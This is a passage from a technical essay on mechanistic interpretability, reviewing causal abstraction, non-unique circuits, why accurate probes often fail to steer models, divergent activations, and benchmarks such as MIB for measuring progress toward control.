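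One clear advantage of straight maps is that they can't store much. A rotation of a layer with 16 units has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to record the answers to a million separate swaps. Straight maps are also less restrictive than they sound. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies within a plane, so a swap along two straight directions can still change the day.

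Geiger and colleagues, who accept rotations, warn that looser rules would let researchers claim that a network represents far too many things. They argue that the best way to approach such questions is through generalization and prediction. One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this. A flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with a different set. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have stayed accurate.

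Causal abstraction can still be useful despite the theorem, but a high score has to be interpreted differently. Researchers should choose how flexible the map may be before they see the results, and fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network for comparison. If both networks score 100%, the trained network's score is no evidence that it uses the algorithm. Researchers should also test the map on inputs that differ from the training examples in ways relevant to the claim. With these precautions, experiments can still rule out many accounts, though more than one may remain.

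### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva avoid having to choose an account by asking whether two models use the same algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is. They define two descriptions as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, so accounts that differ only in wording count as one.

Their test starts with two models whose circuits researchers have already found. It then alters components outside each circuit, which gives new versions that should still use the same algorithms. For each model, the test checks whether its activations are more like those of its own new version than those of the other model. Two sets of activations count as alike if a straight map can turn one into the other. If the two models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own new version only about half the time. The score is

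score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of checks in which a model was closer to its own new version. There are two checks in each round. If half of them come out this way, s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If all of them do, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on models whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, turned each program into a transformer, and generated 100 versions of each. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two count instead. All 600 models were right at least 96% of the time, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them. Models based on the same program scored high when compared with one another. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting programs.

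The test also worked on trained models completing the sentences about two names. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the test is reliable, a researcher who wants to understand how Pythia-2.8B completes these sentences could study Pythia-160M instead.

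This is good evidence that activations can separate algorithms that give the same answers. However, researchers need to know which components lie outside the circuit to run the test, and if several circuits are equally faithful, the result could depend on which one they use. The test also measures similarity with linear maps, so it relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

### How much different tasks need to identify

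Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at them or weighing them repeatedly won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. Likewise, repeating one kind of experiment can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same results for it, but a new kind of experiment might.

They ask researchers to state three things with every result: the quantity they want to know, the interventions they used, and the class of accounts consistent with the evidence. For the network with three identical units, the quantity is the output, the interventions disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and seven circuits are consistent with the evidence. A researcher who reported all this would be unlikely to call one unit "the circuit".

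They also propose that some tasks can tolerate a larger class of open accounts than others:

| Task | What the evidence must identify | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying inputs | The concepts, up to a straight-line mixture | Which concepts are mixed together |
| Steering | The group of directions that a concept belongs to | How concepts within the group are mixed |
| Editing knowledge | Each concept separately | The order and scale of the concepts |

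Suppose that a model represents politeness and topic as two numbers, but a method recovers only their sum and their difference. A classifier can still learn to recover politeness from labelled examples, because politeness is half the total of the two recovered numbers. But an operator who raises the sum by 2 and leaves the difference alone raises politeness by 1 and also shifts the topic by 1. If the method had instead mixed politeness with warmth and left topic separate, the same change would make the answer politer and warmer without changing its subject. Many people who steer models would accept that, but even this mixture is unacceptable for someone editing a single fact, who needs to leave neighbouring facts unchanged.

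This ordering is sensible, though Joshi and colleagues leave to future research the question of how little identification is enough for steering or editing in practice.

The experiments also need enough variety. The sparse shift autoencoder, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. Under certain conditions, it provably recovers each concept, apart from order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, it can't separate them. Adding pairs in which only one of them changes would help, but adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't.

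Researchers don't always make clear how much their evidence leaves open. In Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of the 185 claims that could be scored could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The uncertainty range, which allows for the small number of papers, is 44% to 63%. The rate was highest in papers that search for circuits, where it averaged 64%. Papers commonly patched some components and then called the result "the" circuit, which implies that there is only one.

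These figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation, and seven models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement. People checked claims from 12 of the 50 papers against the originals and found that 84% needed no correction. The researchers didn't choose the papers by a formal sampling method. They also counted hedged wording such as "may encode" the same way as unhedged wording. Excluding phrases that might be mere convention lowered the figure from 53.5% to 47%.

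### What non-uniqueness costs an operator

The definition of a complete account allows for more than one such account. Two accounts are both complete if they make the same correct predictions for the whole stated class of interventions. An operator who wants a certain output will get the same list of interventions that produce it from either account.

The toy network with h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x) provides an example. Suppose that one researcher thinks the size output is the sum of the two units, while another thinks it is the larger of the two. In an ordinary run at least one unit is zero, so the sum and the larger value are always equal. They also stay equal if an operator changes only the unit that is already active. The accounts separate when both units are on:

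| Input | Intervention | Predicted size: sum | Predicted size: larger | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Set h₁ to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −3 | Set h₂ to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −3 | Set h₁ to 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| −3 | Set h₁ to 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

An operator who may change whichever unit is active can get a size of 5 for any input except zero without knowing which account is correct. But if the operator may change only h₁ and x is −3, they would set h₁ to 2 based on the first account and to 5 based on the second, and only 2 gives a size of 5.

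Researchers can also use the disagreement to choose the next test. Setting h₁ to 5 at x = −3 once is enough to reject the second account, while a thousand more tests on the active unit would reject neither. More experiments therefore bring researchers closer to a complete account, provided they choose interventions on which the remaining accounts disagree. If they can't run such an experiment, they can often find an intervention that would be the right choice under every remaining account, such as setting h₂ to 5 here.

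By the same standard, even the strange algorithm with P = x − z correctly predicts the result of every swap its map covers, so an operator could use it to make the network answer 11. But it wouldn't save them any work in choosing an intervention, because building the map requires working out in advance that the answer should be 11, and someone who knows that can set t to 11 directly.

Mistaking one of several circuits for the only one can be a more serious error. In the network with three identical units, an operator who believes the first unit is "the circuit" can rely on it to produce the answer when the other two are disabled, but disabling it won't stop the network from giving the answer. All seven circuits explain equally well how the network can produce the answer, but only the one with all three units shows what an operator has to disable to prevent it.

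In these examples, all the rival accounts are known. In a large model, researchers may have thought of only one account that fits their experiments, when another might fit equally well. They then can't look for an intervention that would distinguish the two, because they know only one of them. The best they can do is test the kinds of intervention and input they expect to use, including combinations unlike those that led them to the account.

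## Whether a known internal cause gives control outside the experiment that found it

Researchers usually find an internal cause by testing a limited set of prompts on one model. An operator needs the same intervention to work on other prompts without damaging other behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability to ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. There are some clear successes, but in several experiments researchers could read information from a model's activations almost perfectly and still couldn't use it to change what the model did.

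### Removing code fences from a model's answers

Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, always puts marks called code fences around its answer when asked for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The fences make a web page display the text as code, but a program that expects plain JSON may reject them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a single direction that removes the fences.

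They built the direction from the model's output weights. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies each number in its final activation by a matching weight for that token and adds up the results. Plain JSON begins with an opening bracket, so this direction favours plain JSON over a fence:

direction = weights for the opening bracket − weights for the fence

The researchers scaled the direction to a length of 1 and added it to the activations in the last six layers. At a strength of 3.5, it removed the fences from every answer, and every answer was still correct and valid JSON. At strengths below 2.5, every answer kept its fences. Neither 100 random directions nor ten directions made from unrelated pairs of tokens had any effect, so a disturbance of the same size isn't enough to remove the fences.

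This is control over a stated behaviour, with a check for side effects. It was probably an easy case, because the behaviour depends on one choice between two tokens and the direction acts on exactly that choice. The 32 test questions were simple sums such as "What is 73+28?", so the result might not extend to longer or more complicated questions. An operator wouldn't need the direction for these questions, because telling the model not to use fences also worked every time.

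### Detecting invented places without preventing invented answers

Galeone and colleagues then tried to control a less superficial behaviour. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, Gemma 2-2B often makes up an answer. It did so for about 70% of invented names. The researchers trained probes on activations from 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, the probes had an AUC of 1, which means they scored every invented name higher than every real one.

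If the model can tell that Norlandia is invented, pushing its activations further in the "invented" direction might make it decline to answer. The results were mostly disappointing:

- A direction from the difference between average activations separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers.
- A detecting direction built from the output weights of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and confident ones, such as "The", cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. The model still answered all 50 real questions.
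- Strengthening an internal feature that responds to unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, didn't change how often the model declined.
- Disabling the 500 neurons in one layer that best separated the two kinds of name had no effect either.

A made-up network shows how a perfect detector can fail to steer. Suppose that one activation, a, is 1 for invented places and 0 for real ones. Another, b, varies between 0 and 0.4 for unrelated reasons. The later layers ignore a and decline to answer whenever b is above 0.5. Three different probes all separate the places perfectly:

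| Probe's score | Invented places | Real places | Effect of pushing the activations in the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | None |
| a + b | 1 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.4 | Raises b, so the model declines more often |
| a − b | 0.6 to 1 | −0.4 to 0 | Lowers b, which makes declining less likely |

Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one of the three probes, but pushing the model's activations along each probe's direction has a different effect. Many directions can be used to detect the same fact, and detecting it doesn't show which of those directions the later layers use.

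Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between detecting directions and a refusal direction, which they built from the output weights of words such as "cannot". For the detecting direction built from cautious words, the angle was about 83°, close to a right angle, and in four models it was always between 78° and 83°. They tested and rejected the idea that a small angle means the detecting direction can also steer. A fence detector built from average activations was also nearly at right angles to the direction that removes fences, although fences are easy to remove. Llama 3.2-1B, whose angle was about 78°, declined to answer every question about invented things without any steering. So nearly the same angle occurs whether a behaviour is easy or hard to control.

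They suggest checking instead whether the direction that changes the behaviour also detects it. The fence direction detected fences almost perfectly, while the refusal direction had an AUC of only about 0.7 for invented names. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it so far comes from two behaviours.

The angle between two steering directions is also a poor predictor of side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the coupling between behaviours. However, the study reports that another method can rank the side effects in advance and predict whether steering will strengthen or weaken each behaviour.

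Galeone and colleagues got better results by turning the detecting direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On new questions, the model declined to answer more often about invented things and almost as rarely about real ones:

| Questions | Declined without steering | Declined with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible invented facts | 13% | 60% |
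| 55 about real things | 0 | 1 question |

The table compares the turned direction only with no steering, so it doesn't show that the turning caused the improvement. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the model declined 80% to 90% of the time at every angle from 0° to 90°, compared with 60% without steering. The original detecting direction did about as well as the others.

The settings also didn't transfer between models. Gemma 2-2B needed a strength of 15, Qwen 2.5-1.5B needed 5, and Llama 3.2-1B responded at 1. The larger Gemma 2-9B resisted the intervention. Most tests used 20 to 55 questions per condition, and all five researchers work at the same company, Alomana, so independent replication would be valuable.

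### Correcting missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers could use a model's activations to correct its mistakes in medical triage. The study used 400 short cases, half written by a doctor and half taken from real patient messages. Doctors judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the other 256 were harmless.

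The language model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, and a second model, Steerling-8B, detected 51, or 35%. But a probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 98.2%.

Accuracy gives the fairer comparison, and it still shows a large gap: the probe classified 96% of cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were right for 70%. Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but that figure is misleading because it subtracts sensitivity from AUC, which measures something different.

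The probe may also have relied partly on cues unrelated to medicine. The doctor's cases included 132 hazards, while the real messages included only 12. A probe that detected only whether the doctor had written a case would classify 80% of all the cases correctly, with an AUC of 83%. The actual probe did much better, but it already had an AUC of 96% at the first layer, before the model had processed the text much. So the activations contain information that distinguishes these cases, but this doesn't establish that Qwen had recognized the hazards and failed to mention them.

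The researchers tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

- Concept steering used a special feature of Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts. An operator can set the strength of each concept between 0 and 1. For each case, the researchers changed 20 concepts associated with its type of hazard.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, of which only a few should be active at once. The researchers set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average levels in cases where Qwen had detected the hazard.
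- What they call activation patching added a direction to Qwen's activations in one layer. The direction was the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards.
- The "truthfulness separator vector" used the same kind of difference, one layer later.

An intervention can also make the model miss hazards it had previously detected, so the researchers counted these too. The concept results cover only the doctor's cases:

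| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
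| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Changing hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Much of the apparent effect may be ordinary variation between answers, because Steerling-8B's original answers involved random word choices. If each answer had a 36% chance of detecting a hazard, regardless of the case, running the model again with no intervention would correct about 36% of the misses and lose about 64% of the detections. Changing random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the detections. The concepts also had little influence to begin with, since 99.92% of their strengths were below 0.01.

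Feature steering changed nothing, even though 3,695 features were associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the features themselves may have been poor. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder on only these 400 cases. On average it used 1,455 of its 16,384 features for each token, so changing 20 might alter very little. This result is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders trained on much larger collections of text.

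The separator vector gave the best results, although it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a strength of 5, it produced a net gain of 10, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so its effect probably depends on the direction. At a strength of 1, it did no better than a random direction, and computing time ran out before the comparison at a strength of 10 was complete.

The scoring makes all of these results harder to interpret. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so it missed answers worded differently, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With an improved program, Qwen's measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. About half of the errors the researchers were trying to correct may therefore have been scoring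 mistakes.

Basu and colleagues say this doesn't bias their comparisons, because they scored steered and unsteered answers the same way. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because steering could "correct" an answer just by changing its wording, even if the answer already recommended the right action. The table also leaves out false alarms on harmless cases, so a model that told every patient to call 911 would get a perfect score in both columns.

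The study gives good reason to doubt that a highly accurate probe guarantees a way to correct the model. It is much weaker evidence that steering has a fundamental limit, which the researchers suggest as a possible explanation.

### Activations that never occur in normal use

Steering can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works. For example, in the toy network with units h₁ and h₂, setting h₁ to 2 when x is −3 turns both units on, which no input could do. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls activations outside a model's normal range "divergent".

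Ordinary patching can easily produce activations outside a model's normal distribution. Suppose a layer has two activations and its normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, for solid shapes without dents or holes, swapping single coordinates between points always gives a point inside the shape only if the shape is a box lined up with the axes. They also found that three methods moved activations in large language models away from their normal distribution: adding the difference between averages, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search.

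They consider a divergence harmless to many claims if the rest of the network gives the same output with or without it. In symbols, a change v is harmless in this sense if

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h)

for every activation h in the relevant set, where ψ is the rest of the computation. For example, if later layers read only whether an activation is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 7 makes no difference to the output. But the change could still mislead a researcher who wants to know what happens inside those layers.

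A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive in normal runs of that kind, and so leads the researcher to the wrong conclusion. In Grant and colleagues' example, a layer with four activations, a, b, c and d, feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network classifies an input as A if the three units add up to more than zero. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the average A and the average B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

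| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First normal A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second normal A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First normal B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second normal B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

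The change turns both Bs into As, as the researcher hoped. But the first B becomes an A only because of unit 3, which is never active for a normal input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think they had found how the network recognizes an A.

This mistake matters less to an operator than to someone explaining the network, because the operator may not care which unit is responsible if the intervention reliably produces the right answer. The greater danger is what Grant and colleagues call a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts tested but alters behaviour in others.

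They extend the example by adding a third class, C, and a number, v, that depends on the context. The network now chooses the class with the highest score:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v − 1

For a normal B, the network chooses C only if v is above 1.25. After the change, unit 3 is 0.5 for the first B, so A scores 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The network now chooses C whenever v is above 0.75. Below that, A and B tie, and the network breaks ties in favour of A. If all the tests used a v of 0.5, the intervention would appear to work perfectly, but it would then fail at a v of 1.

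Grant and colleagues propose a way to keep interventions closer to normal activations. Their method works with distributed alignment search, which looks for the directions that carry a high-level variable:

1. Work out which values the high-level variables should have after a swap.
2. Find ordinary runs in which the variables have those values, and average their activations.
3. Penalize the search when the swapped activations are far from this average.

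On a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. On an artificial task with ten classes, searching with the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions found this way worked better on classes that the search hadn't used. Across 30 searches, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes.

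The better results on new classes are encouraging, but they come from small artificial networks. The method also requires researchers to know the high-level variables in advance. Grant and colleagues add that reducing divergence may still leave hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

### Finding where a fact is and changing it

Early research on knowledge editing cast doubt on the hope that finding an internal cause would show where to intervene. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to trace facts to the middle feed-forward layers of GPT models, and edited weights there to change those facts. This suggested that developers could use tracing to choose which layer to edit.

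In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested that idea and found that tracing gave almost no useful guidance about which layer to edit. They could often replace a fact by editing a different layer from the one where tracing suggested it was stored. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

Editing can work somewhere other than where tracing locates the information, just as someone can change a letter at any sorting office it passes through, regardless of where the sender wrote it. Tracing and editing are also different interventions. Tracing restores an activation for one prompt, whereas editing permanently changes weights that affect many prompts, so we can't infer the result of one from the result of the other.

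### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An internal intervention can work as intended and still be a poor choice if an ordinary method works better. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts that a model might include in its answers. For each answer, a language model gave scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The benchmark combines these as

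overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. Any zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by forcing the concept into an answer that makes no sense. Steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was partly unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. Part of the original problem may therefore have been that researchers chose or labelled the features badly. They also found that keeping very few features active at once may not be crucial for steering, so in the medical study, the large number of active features may have mattered less than the small training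 set.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined side effects more broadly, comparing 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with tests of general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The strongest prompting method used a language model to write a short instruction for each concept. No activation steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than this prompting method did without causing more side effects overall.

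They also tested whether the methods still worked in other languages. On the smaller Gemma model, the average changes relative to no steering, on scales from 0 to 2, included:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
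| A-PSR, a learned direction whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| FLAS, which uses a second network to work out each change | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

For most methods, the intended effect carried over to the four other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish), but the side effects got worse. With the difference between averages, for example, answers expressed the concept just as strongly as in English but lost more than twice as much relevance. A developer who checked only the intended effect would wrongly conclude that the method worked equally well in every language.

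Steering still has some advantages. An operator can adjust its strength continuously, and A-PSR made models express concepts more strongly than prompting did. Someone who cares a lot about the concept might accept the side effects. Yang and colleagues also tested only small models, and their overall measure gives eleven kinds of side effect equal weight, so an operator who cares about only a few might rank the methods differently.

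### Which failures count against interventionism

These failures have several causes, and they have different implications for the theory:

| Cause of failure | Example | Does it count against interventionism? |
|---|---|---|
| The variable was only predictive | A direction that detected invented names but made the model invent more answers | No, the theory predicts it |
| The intervention was artificial | A change that turned a B into an A through a unit that is normally inactive | Not against the causal claim, but it weakens conclusions about normal operation |
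| The new conditions were outside the relation's range | A steering strength that worked in one model but not in another | No, the theory predicts it |
| The method or measurement was weak | Features learned from only 400 medical cases, and scoring by keywords | No, because the test was poor |

A probe that detects a fact in a model's activations but can't be used to steer the model is like a barometer, whose reading predicts a storm but can't be changed to prevent one. Such a probe supports the interventionist distinction between predicting an outcome and changing it. It also counts against the assumption that reading a fact from a model's activations is enough to control what the model does with it.

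Artificial interventions are harder for the theory to accommodate. Under the basic interventionist test, something is a cause if some intervention on it changes the outcome, even one that puts the network into a state it never normally enters. The activations in Grant and colleagues' example pass this test, because changing them changes the answer. This is enough for predicting the effect of that change, but anyone who wants to know how the network produces its ordinary answers should also require the activations to stay within their normal range.

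Woodward's account of invariance leads us to expect failures in new conditions, and these failures also support Cartwright's warning that finding a cause doesn't show where people can use it. For example, an intervention that worked in one setting worked less well, or caused more damage, at a different steering strength or in a different language.

The medical study is harder to classify because the sparse autoencoder may have found features that were only predictive, or useful features that the researchers changed too little. They could separate these explanations by making larger changes to better features and checking whether the answers improve.

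The success of prompting counts against the idea that intervening on internals is always the better way to control a model. This success is also consistent with interventionism, because a prompt is an intervention on the model's input.

Someone could object that this defence makes interventionism impossible to refute, since its supporters can always blame a failure on a weak method or a limited range. This is partly true, because interventionism doesn't predict how widely any particular relation will hold. But a claim about a particular model can be refuted. If Galeone and colleagues claimed that their direction removes code fences from every JSON answer by Gemma 2-2B, one correctly performed test in which a fence remained would refute it. They couldn't save the claim by excluding that answer from the range afterwards.

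## How progress toward control can be measured

One failed test can refute a claim about every input, but it doesn't show whether developers are getting better at controlling a model. For that they need a score, and a score can rise even when control hasn't improved. Suppose steering stops 60% of harmful answers one year and 80% the next. This is progress only if both tests used comparable requests and the newer method doesn't also ruin far more harmless answers.

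### Requirements for a measure

"Closer to control" has a definite meaning only if the measure behind it meets four requirements:

- It names the behaviours, inputs and interventions it covers.
- It penalizes side effects.
- It lets researchers compare different methods on the same test.
- It doesn't fall when someone adds correct knowledge.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. Take the network that adds x, y and z, and a fixed list of 100 tests, of which 50 change the input and 50 swap an internal activation. A high-level model with no internal variables makes no predictions about swaps. Suppose that a researcher adds the variable S = x + y and predicts 45 of the 50 swaps correctly:

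| High-level model | Predictions | Correct | Share of its own predictions | Share of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internal variables | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| With S | 100 | 95 | 95% | 95% |

The researcher knows more than before, but the accuracy of the predictions the model makes has dropped from 100% to 95%. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps that give the predicted result, can fall in the same way when each model is tested only on the swaps it makes predictions about. A score over the whole list of swaps can't fall when someone adds correct predictions. The researcher should still report the five wrong predictions separately, because an operator may prefer no prediction to a wrong one.

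### Faithfulness and completeness of circuits

Faithfulness scores have a similar problem. A common formula is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component is disabled. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and a score of 1 means that it matches the whole network.

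Suppose that a network's preference is a + b − c, and that each unit contributes 1 when it is on and 0 when it is disabled:

| Circuit | Preference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit b is a cause of the preference, but adding it to a perfectly faithful circuit makes the match as bad as having no circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list such reversals among the known problems with circuit scores and credit the finding to 2024 work by Claudia Shi and colleagues.

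Completeness is a stricter test, which Kevin Wang and colleagues used on their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is complete if disabling any group of its components has the same result in the circuit alone as in the whole network. In the network with three identical units, a circuit of one unit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, so it doesn't show an operator how to prevent the answer. A 26-head circuit has too many possible groups for researchers to test them all.

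Both scores depend on how researchers disable components, as Joseph Miller and colleagues showed for faithfulness in 2024. The circuit itself can also change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples and searched for a circuit in each. They also reworded prompts, changed how strongly they corrupted the inputs, and varied the search settings. They used three standard tasks with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

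overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change tested. Part of the variation was there before any search began, because the effect of each connection, even when calculated exactly, differed widely from one input to the next.

Selecting components by a cut-off can turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits. Suppose 10 connections always pass the cut-off, and 20 others are so close to it that each passes half the time. Two circuits will then typically share 15 connections out of 25, an overlap of 0.6, although the network hasn't changed. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits vary. An operator who plans to intervene on particular connections needs this information, because a connection that appears in only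 half of the circuits is a poor target.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers long tested each new method on tasks and metrics they chose themselves. A 2026 review of statistics, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. The best attempt so far at a common test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. It fixes the tasks, models and pairs of prompts used for patching, and keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to that data.

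One track scores methods for finding circuits. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and the benchmark calculates two averages over these sizes. The performance ratio is the average faithfulness, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the whole network. In the a + b − c example, the circuit with a and b does well on the performance ratio and badly on the model distance.

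The table gives model distances, where lower is better, for completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Estimate all the effects from gradients | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The same, averaged over several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
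| Estimate from gradients, but replace activations with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes, so researchers can estimate every connection's effect in a few runs. Averaging the estimates over several points gave the best results overall, and sometimes beat exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone, which misses interactions. The last row shows how much the replacement activations matter, although the comparison slightly disadvantages average activations because the final test used activations from other prompts.

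The other track tests whether a method can find a high-level variable. For addition, the variable is the carried one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, and 30 + 47 doesn't, so moving the "no carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. These are the accuracies in the best layer of Llama-3.1:

| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected single units | Selected sparse autoencoder features | Best later entry |
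|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 91% | 73% | 65% | 94% |
| Carried one | 65% | 58% | 55% | 65% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 89% |

Distributed alignment search did best among the original methods. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the network's own units. The carried one in addition was hard to locate, and in Gemma-2 2B the results were no better than chance. A low score could mean that these models don't carry at all, or that they store the carry in a form no tested method can find.

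The "later entry" column comes from a public competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search training and gained up to 15 percentage points on facts about cities, but nothing on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that the gain may reflect the problem Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps. The entry with the simpler non-linear step did about as well as the more flexible one, which slightly eases that concern.

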